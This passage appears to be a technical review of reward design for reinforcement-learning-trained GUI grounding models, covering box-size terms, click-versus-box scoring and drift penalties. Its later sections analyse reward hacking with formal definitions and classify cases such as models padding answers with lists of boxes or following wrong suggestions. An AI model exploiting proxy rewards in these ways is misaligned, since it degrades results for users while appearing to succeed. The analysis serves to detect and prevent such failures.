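During training, a program can check every point in the list against the target box. Wrong guesses affect only the score, and one correct guess shows the model which element the instruction refers to. In *InfiGUI-G1*, the benefit was greatest on targets that the base model had missed in all 16 attempts. The 7-billion-parameter model found 17.4% of these with its first point, compared with 10.8% after single-point training.

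A deployed agent has no target box to check its points against. If it receives two candidate points for "delete this message" and clicks both, it may delete the wrong message as well as the right one. Eight wrong clicks are also likely to do more harm than one, even though training penalizes them less. A list of points is therefore useful in deployment only if something can choose between them before the agent acts.

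Liu and colleagues account for this by counting only the first point when they measure accuracy. This choice matters most on difficult tests. On UI-Vision, a test of desktop programs, the larger model's first point was correct for 26.1% of the instructions, and at least one of its points was correct for 34.4%. Accepting any correct point would raise the score by 8.3 percentage points, even though the agent cannot tell which points are correct.

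They also report that the model adapts its search to the task's difficulty. The larger model listed 1.4 points on average on ScreenSpot-v2, where it was most accurate, and 2.1 on UI-Vision. The smaller model listed 2.0 or 2.1 on all five tests, so it hardly adapted.

Another option is to train the search and the final choice separately, as *Measure Twice, Click Once* does. One component proposes points and isn't penalised for misses as long as one point hits. A second component, the critic, ranks them and earns a reward for its top choice. The first component can explore freely, while the system still must output a single click.

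The model in *Learning GUI Grounding with Spatial Reasoning from Visual Feedback* (2025) searches by moving a cursor and looking at the result. Its position reward depends only on where the cursor ends up, so visiting many places does not by itself increase the reward. The model loses reward if it stops outside the target, returns to the same position, or passes over the target and ends somewhere else. An any-hit reward would count that last case as a success.

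## Rewards and output formats that constrain box size

Accepting only one guess stops a model from hedging with a list, but it doesn't limit the size of a predicted box. For crops, developers have tried coverage conditions and comparisons within size bins. For boxes around interface elements, they have mainly added a size term to the reward, asked for a point instead of a box, scored the click and the box separately, or kept the policy close to its initial version.

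### The size term in GUI-G1

Zhou and colleagues added their size term after finding that hit and overlap rewards pushed boxes in opposite directions. Let $e_1, \ldots, e_4$ be the errors in the four edges of the predicted box, as fractions of the image's width for the left and right edges and of its height for the top and bottom edges. The term is

$$R_{\text{size}} = \frac{4}{\dfrac{1}{1-e_1} + \dfrac{1}{1-e_2} + \dfrac{1}{1-e_3} + \dfrac{1}{1-e_4}}.$$

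This is the harmonic mean of the four values $1 - e_j$, which measure how close each edge is to its correct position. It equals 1 for a perfect box, and the worst edge affects it most. Zhou and colleagues write out the definition only for the left edge and say the others are similar, so dividing vertical errors by the image's height is an assumption.

The full reward is

$$R = R_{\text{hit}} + 0.25\,R_{\text{IoU}} + 0.125\,R_{\text{size}}.$$

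With these weights, every hit scores at least 1. A box whose centre misses the target can have an IoU of at most 0.5, so it scores at most 0.25. A miss can therefore no longer outscore a hit, which was possible when overlap was the only reward. Among hits, the overlap and size terms decide which box scores higher.

Zhou and colleagues report that adding the size term improved accuracy and IoU and brought boxes closer to their targets' size. They show the improvement in training curves but give no numbers.

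The formula suggests that the size term itself does little for small targets. Take a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a target of 40 by 40 pixels and square predictions with the same centre as the target:

| Side of predicted square | IoU | Size term | 0.25 × IoU | 0.125 × size term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| 80 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.063 | 0.123 |
| 240 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.007 | 0.116 |
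| 400 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.003 | 0.109 |

The 240-pixel square has 36 times the target's area but still scores 0.93 on the size term, because each edge is off by only 100 pixels on a large screen. Its total reward is 0.252 lower than a perfect box's, and the overlap term accounts for 0.243 of this. The size term penalizes shrinkage even less. A 10-pixel square in the middle of the target loses 0.234 through the overlap term and 0.001 through the size term.

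With larger targets, the proportions change, but a box around the whole screen still loses more through overlap than through the size term. If the target is half as wide and half as high as the screen, the box loses 0.188 through overlap and 0.031 through the size term.

The size term matters more once a box is far too large. Between 240 and 400 pixels, IoU is already so low that the overlap term falls by only 0.004, while the size term falls by 0.007. The size term can also separate near misses from distant ones when none of the eight rollouts produces a box that touches the target. The hit and overlap terms are then zero for every rollout, but the size term is still higher for boxes closer to the target. GRPO amplifies these small differences when it divides by the standard deviation. Either effect might explain the improvement Zhou and colleagues saw.

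The second effect arises because the term measures where the edges lie rather than the box's size. A correctly sized box that is 100 pixels too far to the right scores 0.97, more than the 240-pixel square.

### Why the size term failed on its own

When Zhou and colleagues trained with the size term alone, the model failed to produce answers in the correct format. They suspect that the term rewards poor predictions too highly, so that training effort goes to uninformative examples. A right-sized box half a screen's width from its target still scores 0.67, which supports the first part of this explanation.

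It is less clear why this would spoil the format, since an answer without a readable box would presumably score nothing. One possible cause is noise, because without a hit term GRPO amplifies even trivial differences between eight nearly identical boxes, and these runs had no drift penalty to keep the model's output stable.

The formula could also be at fault, because it works as intended only while every error is smaller than the image. Suppose three edges are exact and the right edge is off by twice the screen's width, so the model writes 4,820 instead of 980. Then $1 - e_j$ is −1 for that edge, the denominator is 2, and the term equals 2, twice the score of a perfect box. Unless the training code limits coordinates to the screen, the size term would sometimes reward coordinates far outside it.

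### What the final scores reflect

The final model, GUI-G1-3B, scored 90.3% on ScreenSpot and 37.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro. These were strong results for a small model in May 2025, but they can't be attributed to the size term because Zhou and colleagues also changed several other things.

Because InfiGUI-R1 became less accurate as its written reasoning grew longer, GUI-G1 uses a prompt that asks for the box directly. GUI-G1-3B writes about 40 tokens per answer, compared with more than 100 for InfiGUI-R1. GUI-G1 also trains this model on 17,000 examples instead of the 900 in its analysis runs, after discarding examples that the base model always or never solved.

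Zhou and colleagues also make two changes to GRPO. Its standard form divides each rollout's contribution by the rollout's length, which weakens the penalty for long wrong answers. Replacing the length with a constant raised accuracy on ScreenSpot from 82.3% to 83.2%. The other change gives examples with small targets up to three times the weight of examples with large ones, and the run that tested it scored 83.3%. The size term makes the least difference for these small targets. Zhou and colleagues do not report results for the final model without the size term.

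### Asking for a point

A point has no width or height that could drift. Predicting a point also removes the link between corner errors and hits, and that link probably caused boxes to shrink under the centre-hit reward.

Kang and colleagues provide some evidence that point output suits clicking. In their comparison of position rewards, both runs with point output beat both runs with box output. Supervised fine-tuning for the same number of steps reached 82.6% on ScreenSpot, above the box runs and just below the point runs. But the box and point runs also differ in reward, and the gaps are small enough that chance could have affected the ranking.

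The *MAI-UI Technical Report* (December 2025) found no clear gain from graded rewards when the model outputs a point, which supports using a simple reward in that setting. The report gives no figures for this comparison and doesn't specify which graded rewards the team tried, so it is weak evidence against any particular alternative.

Under a hit reward, a click one pixel inside a button's edge earns as much as one in the middle, although a slightly larger error would miss. Some systems, including *WinDOM* (2026) and *GUI-AC* (2026), use Gaussian rewards that are highest at the target's centre. This also lets clicks in the same group receive different rewards when they all hit.

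Point output also omits an element's size and shape, which a system may need to outline the element or to judge whether it is small enough to need a closer look. MAI-UI can zoom in without this information. It crops a window half as wide and half as high as the screenshot around its first click, then clicks again. On ScreenSpot-Pro, this raised its accuracy from 67.9% to 73.5%.

Zooming in every time can reduce accuracy on easier screens. On ScreenSpot-v2, Pei and colleagues' model had an accuracy of 94.3% without zooming, 91.6% when it always zoomed, and 94.5% when it zoomed only after predicting a small box. Using a rough size estimate to decide when to zoom therefore raised accuracy by 2.9 points over always zooming, but by only 0.2 points over never zooming.

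### Scoring the click and the box separately

AdaZoom-GUI (Pei et al., March 2026) and GUI-C² (May 2026) keep the box but reward it separately from the click. Both models output the click before the box, so an error in a box corner can't move the click, and shrinking the box no longer helps the model hit the target.

In *GUI-C²*, the reward weights are 0.6 for the click, 0.3 for the box and 0.1 for the format. Most of the click's reward depends on whether it hits, and the rest falls gradually with distance. The model crops the screenshot around its click if the predicted box covers less than 3% of the screen. It can crop once more if the next box covers less than 1.5% of the new view or touches its border.

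This use of the box tolerates large errors. The target is only 40 pixels wide, but the 240-pixel square from the table covers 2.8% of the screen and would still trigger the first crop. The box determines whether to zoom, and the amount of zoom is fixed. When *GUI-C²* made the crop smaller for smaller predicted boxes, accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro fell from 46.4% to 43.8%. Letting the model choose whether to crop gave 43.5% and took about eight times as long per example.

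Scoring the click and the box separately doesn't fully separate their training, because GRPO adds the rewards together and applies one advantage to the whole answer. Under the *GUI-C²* weights, an answer with a successful click and a box with an IoU of 0.03 scores 0.71, while one with a perfect box and a click well outside the target scores about 0.4. If both occur in the same group, training favours the first answer, including its poor box. IoU has its full effect only among answers whose clicks are equally good. Even then the effect is modest, because *GUI-C²* omits the division by the standard deviation. Raising IoU from 0.4 to 0.8 adds 0.12 to the reward, while turning a distant miss into a hit adds 0.6.

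The bias of overlap rewards towards oversized boxes also remains, and it is strongest for tiny targets, which are the ones that need a crop. In a related failure shown in *GUI-C²*, the model drew its box around the wrong element, skipped the crop because the box was too large, and clicked in the wrong place.

The published ablations are more informative about zooming than about the box reward. *GUI-C²* reports accuracies of 46.1%, 46.4% and 45.7% for IoU weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, with the click's weight adjusted to match, but doesn't test a weight of zero. Without any crops, accuracy was 37.0%. Pei and colleagues tested the zoom and a separate model that rewrites the instruction, but not the IoU reward. They don't state the value of $\lambda$, which sets the balance between the click and the box. Neither paper compares the sizes of predicted boxes and their targets, so how well the IoU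 reward controls box size remains unknown.

### Holding the policy near its starting point

A drift penalty works on the policy instead of on the box. Let $\pi_0$ be the original policy, and suppose that training maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from $\pi_0$, a standard measure of how much the output probabilities have changed. The best policy then gives each output $o$ with reward $r(o)$ a probability

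$$\pi^*(o) \propto \pi_0(o)\, e^{r(o)/\beta}.$$

Two boxes with the same reward keep their original relative probabilities. A centre-hit reward is the same for every hit, whatever the box size, so the penalty provides the preference for some sizes over others.

The earlier group of eight boxes around the Delete button had an average width of 117.5 pixels, and the seven hits averaged 100. If those eight widths made up the whole original distribution, a weak penalty would let the average fall to 100 pixels but no further. Without a penalty, the average could drift away from 100 pixels. The 100-pixel limit is only approximate under GRPO, which normalises advantages and clips updates.

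The penalty preserves the original model's tendencies, both good and bad. If that model draws its boxes too large, the penalty keeps them large wherever the reward doesn't depend on box size. Under an overlap reward, the penalty slows the growth of boxes but doesn't change which size scores best.

Kang and colleagues propose a penalty that grows with the reward. In GuirlVG, the objective for rollout $i$ is

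$$J_i = A_i - \frac{r_i}{2}\,\beta\, D_i,$$

where $A_i$ is the advantage, $D_i$ is the divergence from the original model, and $r_i$ is the reward, which has a maximum of 2. A well-formatted hit gets the full penalty and a well-formatted miss gets half. Kang and colleagues argue that high-reward answers carry the greatest risk of over-optimisation, so they need the strongest restraint.

With $\beta$ at 0.0001, this change raised accuracy on ScreenSpot from 85.6% to 87.4%. But the factor $r_i/2$ never exceeds 1, so it can only weaken the penalty compared with a fixed one. The gain might come from a lower average penalty. Kang and colleagues didn't test a slightly lower fixed value to rule this out.

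Chance may also have played a part. With $\beta$ at 0.000001 and the same factor, accuracy was only 77.5%, compared with 84.7% with no penalty. Kang and colleagues conclude that too small a penalty harms training, but a penalty this close to zero should give a similar result to no penalty. If such similar settings can differ by 7 points, a gain of 1.8 points needs repeated runs to support it.

Yuan and colleagues compared a plain hit reward with the recipe from GUI-Libra, another training method for GUI agents. That recipe adds a drift penalty of 0.001 and reduces the weight of negative advantages. The average scores of the two approaches were within half a point of each other on every test set. The comparison doesn't isolate the penalty, because the recipe makes two changes, but it gives no sign of a large benefit.

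All these experiments measure click accuracy. GuirlVG tested its penalty only on a model that outputs points, so the penalty's effect on box size is a theoretical prediction.

### Practice in 2026

Recent grounding models mix these approaches. The table gives their accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro in percent:

| Model | Released | Output | Reward for position | Without zoom | With zoom | Scores from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
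| MAI-UI-8B | December 2025 | point | hit | 65.8 | 70.9 | Pei and colleagues |
| AdaZoom-GUI-4B | March 2026 | click and box | hit; IoU | 61.6 | 70.6 | Pei and colleagues |
| GUI-C²-3B | May 2026 | click and box | hit and distance; IoU | 37.0 | 46.4 | *GUI-C²* |
| GroundGUI-8B | October 2026 | point | hit | 63.9 | – | Xie and colleagues |
| BiGrounder-4B | November 2026 | point or box, by task | hit; edge-sensitive score and IoU | 66.6 | – | *BiGrounder* |

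These scores can't be used to rank the rewards, because GUI-C²-3B starts from the older Qwen2.5-VL, the others start from Qwen3-VL, and their training data differ widely. The starting model can account for most of a model's score. Pei and colleagues list Qwen3-VL-4B without further training at 59.5%, only 2.1 points below their trained model without zoom.

Xie, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *GroundGUI*, use the simplest design. Their model outputs a point, receives a reward of 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, and trains without a drift penalty. A hit reward provides no learning signal when every rollout misses, so they add a stage before reinforcement learning. A frozen copy of the model receives the screenshot with the target highlighted, and the model in training learns to match the copy's probabilities for each coordinate digit. Errors in the hundreds digit count more than errors in the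 units digit. This stage gives the model detailed guidance on difficult targets without an overlap reward.

*BiGrounder* keeps box output for tasks that ask for a region, and it controls size much more strictly than GUI-G1 does. Its box reward, taken from an earlier model called Step-GUI, is

$$R = 0.8\,e^{-E} + 0.2\,\text{IoU}, \qquad E = \left(\frac{\Delta_x}{6}\right)^4 + \left(\frac{\Delta_y}{6}\right)^4 + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\Delta_w}{6}\right)^4 + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\Delta_h}{6}\right)^4,$$

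where $\Delta_x$ and $\Delta_y$ are the errors in the centre's position, and $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_h$ the errors in width and height, all in pixels. For the 40-pixel target, a concentric square of 43 pixels scores 0.92, one of 46 pixels scores 0.45, and one of 50 pixels scores 0.13. The 240-pixel square, which got 0.93 from GUI-G1's size term, scores less than 0.01. The exponential part also treats a box that is 6 pixels too wide the same as one that is 6 pixels too narrow, so it lacks the tolerance for extra area that IoU has.

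The fixed tolerance of 6 pixels makes the reward harsh on large elements. A box with the right centre and height but a width of 410 pixels instead of 400 has an IoU of 0.98 but scores only 0.21. Once the size error passes about 10 pixels, the exponential part is close to zero, and only IoU distinguishes bad boxes from worse ones.

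## What the box-size cases show about proxy rewards

Zhou and colleagues describe both drifts in box size as reward hacking. Under stricter definitions, whether that label applies depends on what the box is for, and those definitions fit some of the other cases much better than these two.

### Two rewards that disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected rewards of a policy $\pi$ under two reward functions. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

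$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Some change to the policy raises one reward and lowers the other. If one is the proxy and the other is the true reward, meaning what the designer wants, training could improve the proxy score while making the result worse.

Hit and overlap rewards are a hackable pair. In the earlier Delete button example, the 30-pixel box hits with an IoU of 0.30, and the 250-pixel box misses with an IoU of 0.40. Switching from the wide box to the narrow one raises the hit reward and lowers the overlap reward, and switching back does the opposite. The definition of hackability is symmetric, so we can't use it to tell which reward is faulty.

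Almost every pair of rewards is hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies may choose their outputs at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. A hit reward and a bell-shaped reward that peaks at the target's centre can rank policies differently, even though they may look like coarse and fine versions of the same reward. Suppose one policy always clicks just inside the edge, where the bell-shaped reward is 0.3, and another clicks the exact centre half the time and misses widely the other half. The hit reward scores them 1 and 0.5, while the bell-shaped reward scores them 0.3 and 0.5, which reverses their order.

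Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition may be too strict and stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked. For grounding, the definition therefore establishes that the hit reward can rise while the overlap reward falls, but not that training will cause this or that it would matter to anyone.

### What the box is for

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead defines reward hacking by the outcome of training. A proxy must correlate with the true reward over the behaviour of a base policy, such as the model before training. Reward hacking occurs if training on the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. In one example, a traffic simulation, the proxy is average speed and the true reward is the negative of total commuting time. The trained cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic sped up while the cars on the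 ramps stood still.

A small box with a good centre does no harm if an agent only clicks. For that use, the overlap run would count as reward hacking if its accuracy ended below that of the untrained model. For an application that highlights the element, the centre-hit run would count as reward hacking if its IoU ended below its starting value. Zhou and colleagues report only the direction of these changes, so it is uncertain whether either run qualifies.

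Size can matter even when the final result is a click, as in AdaZoom-GUI, where an oversized box can prevent a useful second look.

For crops, the designer may want a large box. In an illustration by Dong and colleagues, a crop that contains the target but is much larger gets the full reward of 1, while a reward based on the standard F1 score would give it 0. Zhao and colleagues object that the extra content in such crops may distract the model. Yet accuracy rose in all six groups of questions during the stage in which their crops apparently grew, so any distraction must have hurt accuracy less than the sharper view helped it.

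### Exploitation, hedging and drift

A box of the wrong size, or a list that is too long, can come about in different ways.

In exploitation, the model earns reward by doing something the score doesn't penalize, and does worse at the intended goal. The long lists of boxes are the clearest cases. Wang and colleagues' model stopped answering questions when its box reward measured only recall, and Batra and colleagues' model fell to the level of random guessing. Wang and colleagues' result meets Laidlaw and colleagues' definition as long as the starting model got at least one question right, because accuracy fell to zero.

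Hedging is a reasonable response to uncertainty. If a blurred view leaves the position of the school sign unclear, a person might also choose a wider crop. Hedging becomes exploitation when it harms the user in a way the score doesn't count. A containment reward, for example, doesn't penalize extra area, even if every extra pixel makes the result worse for the user.

Drift is a change in a property that the reward ignores. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe it with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Applied to box width $w$, the equation is

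$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[w] = \text{Cov}(\omega, w),$$

where $\omega$ is the probability of an output after an update divided by its probability before. The full equation has a second term for properties whose value can change with the model, such as its internal activations. For width this term is zero, because a given box is equally wide whichever version of the model writes it.

If an update removes the one miss from the earlier group of eight boxes and keeps the hits in the same proportions, $\omega$ is 0 for the miss and 8/7 for each hit. The covariance is then −17.5 pixels, which matches the fall in average width from 117.5 to 100. Average width falls because the widest box missed, even though the reward does not measure width.

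This kind of drift has no fixed direction. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that included another person's suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the models ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the test. When the suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, wrong suggestions had almost no effect by the end of training. The reward was the same in every run, and only its correlation with following suggestions differed. By the same logic, a centre-hit reward would enlarge the boxes of a model whose small boxes missed more often than its large ones.

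Soubki and colleagues distinguish such changes from reward hacking because they can occur even when the reward is correct. The table sorts the reported cases by their most likely origin:

| Study | What changed | Most likely origin | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Boxes shrank under centre hits | Drift | Whether large boxes missed more often |
| Zhou and colleagues | Boxes grew under overlap | Hedging | Whether boxes also grew on easy targets |
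| Zhao and colleagues | Crops grew after blurring | Hedging, and the extra detail in a large crop | How much of the area the model needed |
| Wang and colleagues | Lists of boxes replaced answers | Exploitation | Why the model gave up the answer reward |
| Batra and colleagues | Lists included invented objects | Exploitation | How much the exhaustive annotations contributed |
| Liu and colleagues, *InfiGUI-G1* | Lists of points grew without the line penalty | Exploitation or hedging | Where the extra points lay |

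### Telling them apart

If a model is hedging, its boxes should be larger where its centres are less accurate, as in the one-dimensional example. A plot of box size against centre error, both divided by target size, would show whether a trained model follows this pattern.

Easy targets provide a second check. If the model also draws oversized boxes around a large, unmistakable button, uncertainty about that button can't be the reason. This doesn't prove exploitation, though, because the model may have learned to draw oversized boxes around small icons, where hedging increases the reward, and then done the same for large buttons.

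A more direct test is to resize the boxes. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *ViRA* with models that zoom into very large photographs. Each question comes with a set of versions of a photograph that differ only in one small object, and the set counts as solved only if the model answers every version correctly. The smaller of their two main models, ViRA-9B, usually zooms once, with a box of 1.1 to 1.5 megapixels whatever the size of the object. A variant trained with a different formula draws boxes of 0.3 to 0.7 megapixels and zooms again more often. Both get the object into their last crop on about 95% of the images.

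The zoom tool shrinks each crop to a fixed pixel budget, so a larger box leaves fewer pixels for the object. Lin and colleagues enlarged the variant's boxes around their centres and measured the share of sets it solved, in percent:

| Boxes | 0.5-megapixel budget | 1 megapixel | 2 megapixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant, as drawn | 40.4 | 52.6 | 66.7 |
| Variant, twice the area | 33.1 | 44.5 | 58.1 |
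| Variant, four times the area | 18.5 | 39.8 | 56.8 |
| ViRA-9B, as drawn | 30.5 | 42.4 | 53.9 |

Doubling the area brought the variant close to ViRA-9B, so box size explains most of the difference between them on these photographs.

Much of the extra area in ViRA-9B's boxes was a margin for location errors, as hedging predicts. Halving the boxes' area reduced the share of images where the box covered the object from 95% to 78%. On the images where the smaller box still covered the object, accuracy at the smallest budget rose from 61% to 72%, but Lin and colleagues found no overall benefit from shrinking the boxes. If the boxes had been needlessly large, shrinking them would have sharpened the view without losing the object.

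### Good clicks that the hit test rejects

A model can also score badly when its answer is right. Yuan and colleagues found that some clicks outside the target box still had the intended effect. They count a click as correct if it has the same outcome as clicking the annotated element.

Their program opens a web page, clicks a point and records the result, such as a new page, a dialog or a visible change. It blocks requests that would alter the server, so every click starts from the same state. They ran it on Gitea, a site for hosting code, and Oscar, an online shop, with roughly 700 to 1,000 clicks per page. The area where clicks produced an element's result disagreed with the target box for 17.7% of 4,970 working elements on Gitea and 31.2% of 1,224 on Oscar. Most disagreements came from duplicates outside the box, such as a product's picture and its title, which both open the product page.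 For 2.6% of the Gitea elements, clicks in at least a tenth of the box did nothing.

Yuan and colleagues then executed the clicks of three strong models on 3,586 instructions for Gitea and 1,147 for Oscar. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Model | Gitea: hit test | Gitea: executed | Oscar: hit test | Oscar: executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 82.3 | 84.3 | 91.3 | 93.0 |
| GTA1-7B | 81.1 | 83.2 | 90.1 | 92.6 |
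| Qwen3-VL-8B | 79.7 | 81.9 | 90.3 | 92.3 |

The instructions quoted the target element's text, so they fit an identical copy equally well, which might exaggerate the effect. Yuan and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite the instructions as tasks that a user might give. With the rewritten instructions, 14.3% of the clicks that missed the box on Gitea and 34.8% of those on Oscar still had the intended outcome.

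ScreenSpot-v2 consists of screenshots, so nobody can execute its clicks. The team judged 360 rejected clicks from 11 models by eye, without seeing which model had made each one, and two independent reviewers checked a subset. Excluding unclear cases, 6.4% of the rejected clicks would have worked. The share was 14.4% on web pages but about 1% on phone and desktop screens, where a control usually has one clickable area. It was higher for the three strong models (20.6%) than for the smaller ones (2.9%).

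The estimated undercount of 0.2 to 1.8 points on ScreenSpot-v2 comes from these judgements. Correcting for the undercount raises GTA1-7B's score the most, which narrows UI-Venus-1.5-8B's lead over that model from 2.9 to 1.7 points. Repeating the evaluation doesn't remove the undercount, because the hit test rejects the same good clicks every time.

### Why training survived the error

A reward that rejects good clicks might be expected to teach a model to avoid them. Yuan and colleagues' training runs with and without credit for equivalent elements tested this. The training data were 1,589 Gitea instructions, 313 of which had at least one equivalent element. These are the average accuracies over the three seeds, in percent:

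| Training reward | Gitea, new layouts (outcome) | Oscar (outcome) | ScreenSpot-v2 (hit test) | Mind2Web (hit test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4 | 91.0 | 75.0 | 83.7 |
| Target box only | 85.2 | 89.6 | 80.5 | 86.5 |
| Equivalent elements too | 85.0 | 89.7 | 80.4 | 86.7 |

Results under the two rewards differ by less than a quarter of a point on every test. Accuracy on Oscar fell below that of the untrained model under the hit test, and it fell just as much under the more accurate reward. The hit test's mistakes therefore can't be the cause, though the drop would look like reward hacking if only the hit-test result were known.

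The box reward did no visible harm because its mistakes gave the model nothing consistent to learn. If a page has two identical links and the annotator boxed one at random, clicking either link earns 0.5 on average, and clicking anything else earns 0. GRPO may reinforce the left link over the right one in one group of rollouts, then do the opposite on the next page. These updates roughly cancel, while both links keep their advantage over wrong elements. On 96 held-out instructions with such copies, the untrained model already reached the right outcome 92% of the time, and every trained model did so 100% of the time, even though the trained models clicked the annotated copy in only 27 to 29% of cases. Because the untrained model left so little room for improvement, Yuan and colleagues don't rule out that the richer reward could help elsewhere.

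A containment reward also makes mistakes, but they all favour larger boxes, so they can add up during training. The hit test gives a model much less to exploit. The three strong models' clicks landed inside the box but had the wrong outcome about as rarely as clicks at its exact centre, which did so 1 to 2% of the time.

Laidlaw and colleagues give a general condition under which an imperfect proxy is safe. Let $r$ be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and let $\Delta$ be the change in each reward during training, divided by its standard deviation under that policy. Then

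$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far the trained policy has moved from the base policy. From Yuan and colleagues' counts for Qwen3-VL-8B on Gitea, the correlation between the hit test and the executed outcome works out at about 0.84. The true reward must then rise if the proxy gains more than $0.54\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The largest gain possible for a given $\chi^2$ is $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so training has to achieve a little over half of it.

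The condition also gives a reason to limit drift that looks harmless, such as changes in the width of boxes that hit anyway. These changes increase $\chi^2$ without raising the hit reward, which weakens the guarantee. The guarantee covers only the kind of screens on which the correlation holds, so it wouldn't have prevented the losses on Oscar.

### What to log during training

No single score is enough to tell how a model's boxes are changing. An IoU of 0.5 can come from a box with twice the target's area, a box with half of it, or a box of the right size shifted sideways by a third of its width. If accuracy counts a prediction as correct when any of its guesses is correct, it can rise just because the model makes more guesses. Developers should therefore log box size, IoU, the number of guesses and click accuracy together, even if only one of them is used in the reward.

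Box size is most informative when logged as a ratio to target size rather than screen size. The log should also include the distance between the centres of the predicted box and the target, which is needed to recognise hedging, and a breakdown by target size. For models that reason before they answer, it should also include the share of responses that reach an answer, which would have exposed the failure of Wang and colleagues' recall reward.

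The log should start with the first update. In a second experiment by Soubki and colleagues, on word problems, the internal features they tracked stopped changing after three to five updates, while accuracy on the training questions kept improving. Comparing only the last few checkpoints would have shown no drift in those features.

Most of these checks take almost no extra work because the training program already has the predicted and target boxes. Executing a sample of clicks takes more work and requires a live application, but it is the only one of these checks that measures the goal directly. Repeat runs needn't take much computing either. Each of Yuan and colleagues' training runs took about an hour on eight consumer graphics cards.
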